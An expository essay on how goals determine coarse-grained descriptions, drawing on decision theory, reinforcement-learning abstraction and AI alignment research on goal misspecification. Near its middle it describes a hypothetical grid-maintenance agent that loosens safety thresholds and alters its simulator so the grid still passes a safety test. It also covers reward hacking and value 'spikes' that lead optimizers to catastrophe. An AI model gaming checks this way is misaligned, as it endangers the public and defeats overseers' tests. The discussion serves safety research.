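
This is right about the goal, but it gives up RG-relevance as a guide to what the agent should track, because the government still has to get the letters right. Most local details in a magnet near its critical point fade with scale, but when people read the spins, five of them can decide what happens to a city, and no exponent calculated for the strip as a magnet would reveal this. One could try to renormalize the whole situation, soldiers included, but nobody knows how. Machta and colleagues acknowledge that many sciences lack the clear separation between small and large scales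 that makes the method work in physics. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to apply renormalization to neural networks and face a related difficulty. Distance or energy supplies a natural scale in physics, but "nearby" can mean several things in a network, so researchers have to find and justify a suitable scale. The same problem arises for an army, since a general with a radio may have more contact with a distant regiment than with the farm next door.

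The bound on the agent's loss also requires utility to change smoothly as the coupling shrinks, and this condition fails for a dangerously irrelevant variable. The agent must already know its utility function to check for such failures.

The argument also applies only to agents that already care about large and lasting outcomes. The renormalization group can help such an agent a good deal in deciding which details to ignore, but it gives no reason to care about those outcomes. A family that keeps a grandmother's letters, for example, wants to preserve something small for decades. Replacing the letters with other pages of the same average darkness would lose her words without changing any large-scale property of the house.

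## The coarse-graining that a goal itself induces

The family with the grandmother's letters already knows what it wants to keep, so it could settle its goal first and describe the house only as finely as that goal requires. The simplest such description is the value partition, which groups together states that are equally good under the goal. This avoids the problem that physics gives the family no reason to care about anything. But grouping states by value works poorly for planning, and it is unclear how a goal can determine the level of description before someone has defined the goal.

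### Telic states

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, build a theory of learning on goal-based grouping. Most models of learning give an agent a fixed set of states and let it find out which ones are rewarding. Amir and colleagues start with the goal and derive the states from it. They define an *experience* as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal $g$ as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions $A$ and $B$ belong to the same *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) when the goal ranks each at least as high as the other:

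$$A \sim_g B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad A \succeq_g B \ \text{ and } \ B \succeq_g A.$$

The ranking covers distributions because an agent chooses how to behave, and chance partly determines what follows. Suppose a gambler with two levers cares only about the expected number of wins. Pulling the left lever every time and alternating between the two belong to the same telic state if both levers pay out equally often, but to different ones if the left lever pays out more often.

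*Goals and the Structure of Experience* traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century. He argued that people class different objects as cups because all of them are useful to someone who wants to drink, not because of any underlying similarity.

Exact ties are rare in noisy settings, so *Learning telic-controllable state representations* treats two distributions as equivalent when their chances of success differ by at most a small $\epsilon$. Taken literally, this rule doesn't produce a partition. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a 50% chance of success is equivalent to 58%, and 58% to 66%, but 50% isn't equivalent to 66%. The paper's worked example uses fixed thresholds, which do produce a partition but separate some nearly equal chances.

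### Why equal value isn't enough for planning

Suppose that a system has four states, of which $a$ and $b$ are good and $c$ and $d$ are bad. It moves between them as follows:

| Present state | Value | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | good | $a$ with probability 0.9, $c$ with probability 0.1 |
| $b$ | good | $b$ with probability 0.1, $d$ with probability 0.9 |
| $c$ | bad | $a$ or $b$ with equal chance |
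| $d$ | bad | $a$ or $b$ with equal chance |

The value partition, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, doesn't have autonomous dynamics, because the next state is good with probability 0.9 from $a$ but only 0.1 from $b$. A visit to $a$ lasts ten steps on average, and a visit to $b$ about 1.1. An agent that could choose its starting state should therefore choose $a$, but the value partition puts $a$ and $b$ in the same cell.

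To repair the partition, we split any cell whose members have different chances of moving to some cell, and repeat until no cell needs splitting. The first pass separates $a$ from $b$. The states $c$ and $d$ can stay together, since each leads to $a$ or $b$ with equal chance. The result is $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{c,d\}$, the coarsest partition that separates the states the goal distinguishes and in which the current cell determines the chances of moving to each cell next.

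Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, call this kind of grouping a *bisimulation* or a *model-irrelevance abstraction*. When the agent can act, two states $s$ and $s'$ may share a cell only if they have the same reward and

$$P(C \mid s, \alpha) = P(C \mid s', \alpha) \quad \text{for every action } \alpha \text{ and every cell } C.$$

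Ranking whole experiences doesn't remove the need for this condition, because Amir and colleagues also let the agent choose its next action according to the telic state of its experience so far. A goal that counts good steps would rank "start in $a$" above "start in $b$", which puts these two prospects in different telic states. But the records $a,a,a$ and $b,b,b$ contain the same number of good steps and so share a telic state, although their prospects are very different. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that telic states are "not necessarily Markovian", so the present one may not be enough to predict the next.

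An agent may accept a small violation of the condition in exchange for fewer cells. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, use a bound on what this can cost over $H$ steps:

$$\epsilon_{\text{rep}} = H\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\eta_P.$$

Here $\eta_R$ is the largest difference in reward between two states in the same cell. For each such pair of states, we also add up the absolute differences in their probabilities of moving to each cell, and $\eta_P$ is the largest of these sums. If $a$ and $b$ had staying probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, then $\eta_P$ would be 0.04. Over ten steps, merging them could reduce the agent's total reward by at most 2 units out of a possible 10. Over a hundred steps the bound is 200 units, which is more than the possible 100, so it gives no guarantee. How coarse a description the agent can safely use therefore depends on how far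 ahead it plans.

Bisimulation resembles the causal states of Shalizi and Moore, but causal states group records of an observable by what they predict about its future, while a bisimulation groups the states of a model and never merges two with different rewards. Suppose an observer of the four-state system records only "good" or "bad". After a bad step and then a good one, the chance of another good step is 50%. After two good steps in a row it is 82%, and after three it is 89%. Each extra good step makes it more likely that the system is in $a$, so each length of run has its own causal state. An observer who can tell $a$ from $b$ needs only the three cells.

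### What prediction alone would merge

Grouping histories only by what they predict can lose distinctions that matter for a goal. With a fair roulette wheel, every record of past spins gives the same probabilities for future spins, so all the records belong to one causal state. But a gambler who has bet on red still needs to distinguish red from black to know whether the bet won.

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, find the same problem in a method for extracting coarse causes and effects from detailed data. Chalupka and colleagues, who developed this method, merge two causes if they give every effect the same probability. They merge two effects if those effects are equally probable under every cause. Kinney and Watson apply the rules to an invented example about smoking and age at death, with these probabilities:

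| Habit | Death before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Doesn't smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The first and last columns are identical, so the method merges dying before 50 with living past 90. For one purpose this is correct. Someone who wanted to infer a dead person's smoking habits would learn exactly the same from either age. But the person deciding whether to smoke has the following utilities, to which the last column adds the expected utility of each habit:

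| Habit | Death before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | −950 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 2,150 | 1,772 |
| Smokes another brand | −990 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 2,145 | 1,729 |
| Doesn't smoke | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 1,947 |

The two merged outcomes differ by 3,050 to 3,135 units of utility, depending on the habit. The method also keeps the two kinds of smoker apart because the probabilities differ by 0.002 and 0.004, differences that hardly matter to someone deciding whether to smoke at all.

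Kinney and Watson replace both rules. Two effects share a cell only if they have the same utility under every cause, which keeps all four age bands separate. Two causes share a cell if both maximize expected utility or neither does. Since not smoking is best, the two kinds of smoker share a cell.

They also tried their method on 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-temperature data from the Pacific, where the original method had found the wind patterns behind El Niño and La Niña. For an agent with a strong preference for water near 26°C, the new method picked out only one distinctive wind pattern, an extreme version of the one that leads to El Niño.

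The rule for causes sorts them only into best and not best, which is a serious weakness. It would put a habit that killed almost everyone before 50 in the same cell as smoking. A committed smoker couldn't use it to choose a brand either, although Marlboro has the higher expected utility in this example. Grouping causes by equal expected utility, as Kinney and Watson do in a preliminary step, would separate the two brands again, because 1,772 isn't equal to 1,729. They set out to avoid that separation. Someone has to decide how large a difference in utility is worth recording.

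### Agents that grade their own labels

An agent that learns from experience may have to choose its own coarse-graining while it acts. One natural way is to score each candidate coarse-graining by how well it predicts its own next label, then act through the one with the best score. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this method can fail permanently.

The hard case has four states, which we can picture as an entrance, two rooms and a treasury. The entrance leads to room A or room B at random. Pressing the left button in room A, or the right button in room B, gives a small chance of reaching the treasury, where the agent stays and collects rewards. Every other move puts the agent in A or B at random.

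An agent that labels the rooms separately has to predict the equivalent of a coin toss at almost every step, while one that calls both of them "room" can predict "room" and nearly always be right. The merged labels therefore score better, whatever the agent does. But an agent that uses them can't match the button to the room, so each press is right only half the time. It can't detect this mistake from the labels it collects, because they fit its description perfectly.

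Kandemir and Çelikok measure the damage by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best policy from the start. They show that after an initial period, regret grows by at least $H/128$ per episode of $H$ steps. Regret is therefore linear in the number of episodes, so the agent never learns to do better. Requiring the agent to predict rewards as well doesn't help, because the rooms have the same reward and both sets of labels predict it exactly. A bisimulation would separate the rooms, since the left button can lead to the treasury only from A.

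The theorem doesn't cover every agent that relies on prediction. Each candidate is tested against a target that depends on the candidate itself, so a vaguer one gets an easier test. Shalizi and Moore avoid this problem by fixing the observable first. Kandemir and Çelikok likewise find that predicting the raw observations gives all the candidates a common target. But an agent that is curious about the raw observations can still prefer a worse action because it produces more varied observations. The algorithm that performs best in their comparison scores candidates using predictions of value. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

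Grouping states by value can also mislead an agent that is still learning, even if the grouping would work well for an agent that already knows what to do. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a standard learning algorithm can make an unlimited number of mistakes with a coarse-graining that supports a nearly optimal policy. In the proof, three states share a cell. The algorithm tries each action many times in two of them and concludes that no action leads from the cell to the goal.

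### How people choose the grain

People seem to consider their goals when deciding how much detail to include. Kinney and Lombrozo's *Building compressed causal models of the world* reports six experiments in which 2,364 participants judged or wrote causal claims at different levels of detail. When participants had no practical decision to make, they tended to prefer the coarser claim if it lost no information and the more detailed claim if the coarser one lost a lot.

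The fourth experiment added a decision about which headache medicines to stock in an imagined pharmacy. Type-1 Reptol helped 85% of patients in one version and 98% in another, type-2 Reptol helped 70%, and each type of a rival drug helped 1%. Some participants had to stock every medicine that helped at least half of patients, which made the type of Reptol irrelevant. They rated "Reptol causes reductions in the severity of headaches" about as highly as the same claim about type-1 Reptol. Others had a threshold of 80%, which ruled out type 2, and they preferred the claim about type-1 Reptol. Their preference was stronger when the difference between the types was larger.

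The fourth experiment excluded 408 people for failing comprehension checks and kept 372, although Kinney and Lombrozo found similar patterns when they included everyone. Exclusions are less of a concern in the fifth experiment, which dropped only 20 people and kept 400. These participants summarized the evidence in their own words, and again wrote coarser summaries when the type of drug didn't affect their decision.

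Kinney and Lombrozo explain the results by the *value of lost information*. The value of knowing something is how much it raises the expected utility of the agent's best choice, on average. If $O$ is a detailed set of observations and $\hat O$ a coarser version, the loss is

$$\text{VOLI}(O, \hat O) = \text{VOI}(O) - \text{VOI}(\hat O).$$

With the 50% threshold, knowing the type of Reptol changes no decision, so the loss is zero. They also consider an agent that only wants to predict an effect and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For this agent, the value of the lost information equals the number of bits lost. Pure prediction is then one goal among many, and under it every predictive distinction matters.

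The philosopher James Woodward resists letting individual interests determine the grain of a causal description. In reply to Kinney and Lombrozo's commentary *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, he points out that if the effect of interest is a thermodynamic variable, a few other thermodynamic variables retain nearly everything in the molecular description of a dilute gas that makes a difference to it. He is right that this doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But his condition leaves open which effect is of interest, and a person's goals can determine that.

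### Can a goal settle the level at which it is defined?

Kinney and Watson anticipate the complaint that their method is trivial because it "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent". They answer that goals always guide scientific discovery. This is a reasonable defence for a scientist who knows which sea temperatures are desirable and wants to find out which winds matter, but it doesn't help someone who is still trying to define a goal.

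Using a utility function to induce a partition of states is circular, because someone must first choose the states it assigns numbers to. In the smoking example, the utilities belong to four age bands. Whoever chose those bands had already decided to treat death at 50 and death at 69 as the same outcome, and no calculation from the table can show whether this was a mistake. Amir and colleagues' theory has the same limitation when they apply it to rats choosing between two drinking wells. They describe the task with seven observations and three actions, and each rat's goal with three weights, for larger drinks, shorter waits and a preferred side. If a rat had also cared about the temperature of the drink, this analysis couldn't have discovered it.

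Defining utility over microstates would avoid the circle, since no distinction would be missing, but the function would be far too long to write down. A better reply is that people can adjust a goal and its level of description together. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* takes this view, holding that what an agent distinguishes and what it values emerge together. Suppose a charity sets out to feed children and counts the calories they receive. It then finds children who get plenty of calories but have scurvy, so it starts to distinguish fed children who get enough vitamin C from those who don't. To make this change, the charity only had to judge that a child with scurvy is worse off than one without it. It didn't need a complete utility function, because people can often compare concrete cases before they can state a general rule.

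*Learning telic-controllable state representations* automates a version of this adjustment. In its example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a corridor, and its goal is to end in a region on the right rather than one on the left. The agent can change its usual behaviour only by a limited amount at a time, so when the right-hand region moves further away, it can no longer reach the preferred telic state in one change. The algorithm then creates an intermediate telic state, ranks it between the agent's present one and the preferred one, and returns the result as a new goal. The agent can reach the original target from the intermediate state.

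This shows that a goal and its states can change together without overturning the original ranking. But the algorithm places the new boundary according to what the agent can reach, so the criterion is again control. The charity, by contrast, split its cell because the children in it were not equally well off.

The reply therefore shows that a goal can guide a description before the goal is complete, but only if the agent sometimes sees more detail than its current description records. A charity whose staff read only calorie totals would never learn about the scurvy, just as the agent with merged rooms never discovers that there are two rooms.

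It is also unclear what goal repeated adjustment would lead to. Kandemir and Çelikok describe an agent that moves its goals towards the situations its own behaviour tends to produce, and they list as an open problem whether the goals eventually stop changing, and what they would then be. If the charity had begun with body weight instead of calories, or had met children with anaemia before it met any with scurvy, it might have ended up with a different goal.

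## What a coarse-grained state is worth

Before the charity learned about scurvy, its category "fed" included both healthy children and sick ones. Many cells people use are mixed like this, because people can't observe or haven't thought of every distinction that matters to them. An agent that must choose between mixed cells needs a value for each, and the obvious choice is an average.

### Jeffrey's rule

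The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory of such averages in 1965. In his theory, agents assign values to propositions. A macrostate corresponds to the proposition that the system is somewhere in a particular cell. The value of a proposition $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid A)\,U(w),$$

where $w$ runs over the microstates. Each microstate counts in proportion to its probability, given that $A$ is true.

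Suppose someone splits $A$ into smaller cells $A_1, \dots, A_n$, values each by the same rule, and averages the results. The chance of being in $A_i$ times the chance of $w$ within $A_i$ is just the chance of $w$, so

$$\sum_i P(A_i \mid A)\,V(A_i) = \sum_i \sum_{w \in A_i} P(A_i \mid A)\,P(w \mid A_i)\,U(w) = V(A).$$

The fine and coarse descriptions therefore always agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the rule for any finite partition of $A$, and the partition's cells can themselves be uncertain prospects.

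The three molecules from the first section illustrate the rule. The goal was to have at least two of them on the left, and the cells "together" and "split" each contained both successes and failures. Suppose each molecule is on the left with probability 0.9, independently of the others. "Together" then has probability 0.730, nearly all of it from LLL, and is worth 0.999. "Split" has probability 0.270 and is worth 0.9. The average of these values, weighted by the cells' probabilities, is 0.972, which equals the chance of success calculated directly from the eight microstates. If each molecule were equally likely to be on either side, both cells would be worth 0.5. The value of a mixed cell therefore depends on the agent's probabilities as well as its goal.

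The rule doesn't need a finest level of description either. A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay comparing Jeffrey's theory with an older rival, proposes taking the rule for merging two cells as basic. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, then

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage published the older theory in 1954. Savage separates *states*, which the agent can't control, from *outcomes*, which the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state, and each outcome has the same utility in every state where it occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, outcomes must therefore be specific in every way that matters. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade" isn't specific enough, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather".

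Nobody can describe outcomes that fully, so Savage accepted that people make decisions within *small worlds*, simplified models that group many states together. But an analysis of a small world can go wrong in a way that only a finer description reveals.

Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar (weak) or two dollars (strong) tomorrow, with equal chances, and a gambler cares only about dollars. A bet that pays one euro if the euro is strong is worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$ dollar to the gambler, and a bet that pays one euro if it is weak is worth 50 cents. Now suppose an analyst describes the outcomes in euros and treats "win one euro" as equally good in both states. The analyst uses Savage's method, which infers beliefs from preferences between bets. Since the gambler values the first bet twice as highly, the analyst concludes that a strong euro has probability $\tfrac{2}{3}$.

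This does no harm as long as all the bets pay in euros, because the two errors cancel. But suppose the gambler can choose between a bet that pays $1 if the euro is strong and one that pays $1.50 if it is weak. With the inferred probabilities, the first bet is worth 67 cents and the second 50 cents, so the analyst recommends the first. This is the wrong choice, because with the true probabilities the first is worth 50 cents and the second 75 cents.

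Refining the outcomes fixes this error but creates another problem for Savage's theory, which requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states (an "act"). Some of these acts are impossible, such as one in which the agent drinks lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Jeffrey's theory avoids these impossible acts and lets the value of winning a euro depend on the exchange rate, but it usually can't recover a unique set of probabilities from an agent's preferences.

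Savage admitted that he couldn't give criteria for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further. He regards small worlds as things people construct. He also regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy with gambling in a pure game of chance, which may or may not be convincing in a given case. Jeffrey's rule doesn't remove the need for judgement. It guarantees that coarse and fine values agree when they come from the same probabilities and utilities, but someone who guesses the value of a coarse cell can still discover by splitting it that the guess was wrong.

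### Must a goal start from complete physical states?

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, uses Jeffrey's approach to argue against what he calls *reductive utility*. On that view, a utility function takes a complete physical description of the world as input, and a computer could calculate its output to any desired accuracy.

Demski objects that such a function would need its own way of detecting everything the agent cares about. If the input is a list of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function must identify beauty from that list. Agents can think about tables and chairs without first reducing them to particles, so he would let agents assign value directly to propositions about those things.

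He also objects to the requirement that utility be computable. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the complete history of a world day by day will find the press if there is one and otherwise search forever. The agent's expected utility can still be easy to calculate. If it gives probability $2^{-(t+1)}$ to pressing the button on day $t$, for $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to never pressing it, then after $n$ days without a press, the chance that it will ever press the button is $1/(1+2^n)$. The expected utility starts at 0 and falls to −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two.

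One reply is that the first objection applies only to the choice of input. A utility function can be defined in a macroscopic ontology from the start, with people or wild nature among its basic terms. The agent then uses microscopic physics when it learns a more detailed model of how those things behave. The same critic doubts that Jeffrey's approach deals with computability in general. Suppose the button is pressed on day $n$ exactly when a randomly chosen computer program halts after $n$ steps. Anyone can simulate this process, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed.

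Demski answers that a fixed list of macroscopic terms may not capture how people move between ontologies. An economist's account of a party and a hippie's account of its "good energy" are largely about different things, and reconciling what each values takes philosophical work that may never be finished. The critic thinks this reflects people's only partly coherent preferences and doesn't apply to ideal agents.

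The reply answers the first objection, and Demski accepts that the critic's position is one way to avoid defining utility on microstates. But the reply applies to an agent whose utility is the same for every microstate within a macrostate. When people write a macroscopic goal for someone else to pursue, a single macrostate can contain microstates that they would value very differently.

### Averages and selection

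Physicists also treat all the microstates in a cell alike. This works because the behaviour they predict is *typical*, meaning that nearly all the microstates in the cell share it, and because nothing selects the exceptions. Some microstates of a gas that fills a box would lead all its molecules back into the left half within a minute, but nobody has to plan for them. Exceptions matter when an experimenter prepares them, as in the spin echo, or has a tool that acts on a difference the coarse-graining ignores, as the chemist does with the Whifnium piston.

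An agent that optimizes is a tool of this kind. Suppose that 99.9% of a cell is worth 10 and the other 0.1% is worth −1,000. The average is

$$0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times (-1{,}000) = 8.99,$$

so the cell looks better than another in which every state is worth 8. That is the right choice if chance decides where in the cell the agent ends up.

Now suppose that the agent draws $n$ plans at random from those that lead to the cell and carries out the one that takes the least effort. Suppose also that the bad states take the least effort to reach. The agent avoids them only if none of the $n$ plans leads to one, which has probability $0.999^n$.

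| Plans compared | Chance of a bad state | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.99 |
| 10 | 1.0% | −0.05 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −86 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −629 |

Comparing ten plans is enough to reduce the cell's value to zero, even though every plan reaches the cell and counts as a success under the agent's description.

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results on a simulated safety test. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the grid still passes the test. If nobody were trying to produce few outages and a passed test, most grids with both would be well run, but this agent has produced one that is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

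Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer here if we apply it to the right proposition. The figure of 8.99 is the value of the cell $C$ given only that the system is in it. Once the agent has chosen a plan $a$, it needs the value of being in $C$ *as a result of that plan*:

$$V(a) = \sum_C P(C \mid a)\,V(C \text{ and } a).$$

Replacing $V(C \text{ and } a)$ with $V(C)$ is safe if the plan doesn't change the relative probabilities of the states inside each cell. Physicists can usually rely on something close to this when they let a gas expand, but a planner can't assume it, because choosing one plan over another can change which states in the cell are likely.

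Selection doesn't lower expected value if it is unrelated to value. If good and bad states were equally easy to reach, the expected value would stay at 8.99 however many plans the agent compared. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a measure's correlation with what people want doesn't show that maximizing the measure is good for them, but adds that some measures remain useful under optimization.

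Exceptions may be unsafe for an agent to ignore however rare they are. Cross and colleagues study a world whose states vary continuously, and consider agents whose values differ from people's by more than a small tolerance only in a region of small probability. They prove that, however small the tolerance and the probability, some such values would still lead a sufficiently powerful optimizer to the worst state. The proof constructs these values by adding a thin spike to people's own value function at the state people like least.

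One of their models of optimization shows why thinness offers so little protection. An agent with values $g$ and optimizing power $k$ changes the initial probability $p(x)$ of each state to

$$\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

Physicists use the same form for the probabilities of states at a given temperature, with low energy in place of high value. In a simplified case, the spike scores 1 and every other state scores 0.9. If the spike starts with a probability of one in a million, the agent has an even chance of ending up there when $k$ reaches about 138. If it starts at one in a billion, $k$ must reach about 207. A spike that is a thousand times rarer therefore requires only 50% more optimizing power.

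Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such values exist, and that the example they construct isn't particularly natural. Without a model of which values training tends to produce, nobody can say how likely it is to produce values like these.

### Goals that omit an attribute

An attribute missing from a goal can differ between states that the goal treats as equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave an influential early analysis of this problem. Their first theorem, described in the opening section, is that a machine whose optimization converges drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. They note that this needn't be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem identifies when optimization eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name. This happens, whichever attributes the objective includes, exactly when two conditions hold:

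- an omitted attribute can fall far enough;
- for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a bounded set.

Loosely, the second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. It tends to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there already is. It fails for someone who cares only about the total in two bank accounts. A machine told to maximize the first account would empty the second into it, and the owner would lose nothing. In the content-recommendation example, where attention is limited, utility rises at first as the system improves the attributes in its objective, then levels off and falls.

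More recent work by Cross and colleagues relaxes the assumption that the objective leaves out some attributes. They consider objectives that include every attribute and always favour more of each, but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that such an objective can lead to a given low level of utility exactly when some state on the *Pareto frontier* has utility that low. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another falling.

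For the recommendation system, the best total is 20, and leaving out two attributes reduced it to about 14. If the objective includes all four attributes but gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others, the system raises revenue to almost 10 and the total falls to about 10.3, which is worse than leaving out two attributes. No such objective can push the total below 10, because that is the lowest total on the frontier.

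Marklund and colleagues ask whether coarse-graining makes a safe goal easier to specify. They divide outcomes into cells within which value is constant, and treat the values of different cells as independent. Let $p$ be the highest average chance that a capable agent has of reaching any one cell. The objective must then contain at least $D/p$ bits of information about people's preferences, where $D$ grows with the gap between safe performance and what an arbitrary goal would achieve. If safe performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves 0.01, on a scale up to 1, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. The minimum is then about 2.3 billion bits when $p$ is one in a billion, and about 2,300 bits when $p$ is one in a thousand.

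They doubt that larger cells help much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, if an agent can reach one outcome in a cell, it can reach them all. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for large cells. An agent may be able to keep a town's lights on all winter even if it can't bring about most of the exact histories in which they stay on.

Other recent papers are more cautious about what follows from an imperfect goal. *Reward hacking* means doing well on a stated objective and badly on the intended one. Researchers call an objective "hackable" if it ranks some pair of strategies in the opposite order from the true goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing an objective is hackable doesn't tell us whether the strategy the agent actually chooses will be good, poor or catastrophic. In *Against Proxy Optimization*,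 Neth (2026) suggests that the conditions under which a simplified utility function becomes harmful are a problem for applying decision theory. This worry naturally applies to Savage's small worlds, since anyone who analyses a decision in one is already using a simplified utility function.

### Refining, penalizing and limiting

The most direct remedy is to split the cell and give the bad states their own. This works for exceptions already identified. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a known failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Refinement also becomes harder to manage, because a hundred yes-or-no distinctions can produce up to $2^{100}$ cells.

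Penalizing atypical states without specifying what is wrong with them still requires someone to choose variables. If every microstate in the cell is equally probable, each bad one is as probable as each good one. Only the *set* of bad states is improbable, and a penalty can't target that set without a variable that distinguishes it, such as the sensor thresholds in the grid. A penalty would also discourage unusual states that people want, such as a hospital in which nobody catches an infection.

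Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine an ideal version of this remedy, in which the machine must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, if the objective values the included attributes as people do. The drawback is that the machine must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

Instead of relying on averages, designers could have the agent minimize its largest possible regret. In the example above, choosing the mixed cell could leave the agent 1,008 worse off than choosing the safe one, while choosing the safe cell could leave it at most 2 worse off, so it would take the safe cell. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this idea to training. Suppose that situations in which the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour become more common after training. The paper proves that an agent with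 a nearly optimal average score in training may still pursue the substitute, whereas one that nearly minimizes its worst expected regret can't. However, the second agent's average is lower when nothing selects the bad cases, and the method works only if it considers those cases.

Another approach leaves the goal alone and limits how hard the agent pursues it. Cross and colleagues mention *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of actions instead of taking the very best. If a random action has a 0.1% chance of ending badly, an action from the top half has at most a 0.2% chance, even if every bad action scores well. For the mixed cell, choosing from the top half guarantees an expected value of at least 7.98, but choosing from the top tenth lowers the guarantee to −0.1. The limit protects people only if ordinary actions are fairly safe, and the agent gives up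 whatever the very best plans would have achieved.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Suppose some of the best uninformed strategies can turn out better than others. Then, however few bits a designer can send, there is an objective that, combined with some positive level of optimization, does better than acting without information. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that level.

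People can also correct the objective as the machine works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have the person repeatedly choose which attributes to include in the objective, based on how much utility each would add for the resources it uses. In the recommendation example, this favours whichever attribute is scarcest at the time. They prove that the process converges to the best feasible state if returns diminish and the machine leaves the other attributes unchanged at each step. But the person has to keep track of the attributes that the current objective omits, and the machine must not change the world faster than the person can react.

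## Whether different agents must share the same macrovariables

To correct a machine's objective as it works, people have to tell it which attribute to add, and the machine has to understand that attribute as they do. A word such as "tree" or "warm" usually means the same thing to two people, but a machine that has learned its own model of the world might divide things up differently. John Wentworth, who studies how agents form concepts, thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because there are a limited number of good macrovariables and most capable agents will find them. If he is right, people could state goals in terms that those agents already have.

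### The pointers problem

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from two features of human values that are hard to combine. People value the actual state of things, not just their estimate of it, as in the earlier example of the partner's hidden affair. But they describe what they value with *latent variables*, which are quantities they infer rather than observe directly, such as another person's happiness. Some latent variables match nothing in the world. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helper should do.

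The *pointers problem* is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. A helper that adopts the person's model also adopts its mistakes. If the helper uses a better model, the inputs to the person's utility function may be undefined.

Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a machine shows someone pictures of possible worlds, one of which contains a distant massacre. The person ranks that world lower only if the pictures show the massacre, so the machine may conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. Watching what people do has limits too, because without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a model and a goal (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

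Still, some latent variables clearly correspond to something in the world. An alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees.

### Information that matters far away

Wentworth starts from the idea that an abstraction of a thing keeps the information about it that matters far away and drops the rest. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a gear, which contains a huge number of atoms, though we need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. In many systems, chaos erases the other details. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, small uncertainties about their positions grow until anyone can predict only conserved quantities, such as the total energy. Koch-Janusz and Ringel use a closely related rule to choose block spins, keeping the information a region carries about distant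 spins.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* combines three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought.
- A wide variety of learning systems arrive at roughly the same summaries.

The first two are empirical. Wentworth hopes to settle much of the third with mathematics.

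### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states the idea precisely. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world. A variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions. The first is *mediation*, which means that once we know $\Lambda$, neither part gives us any more information about the other.

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

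The second is *redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

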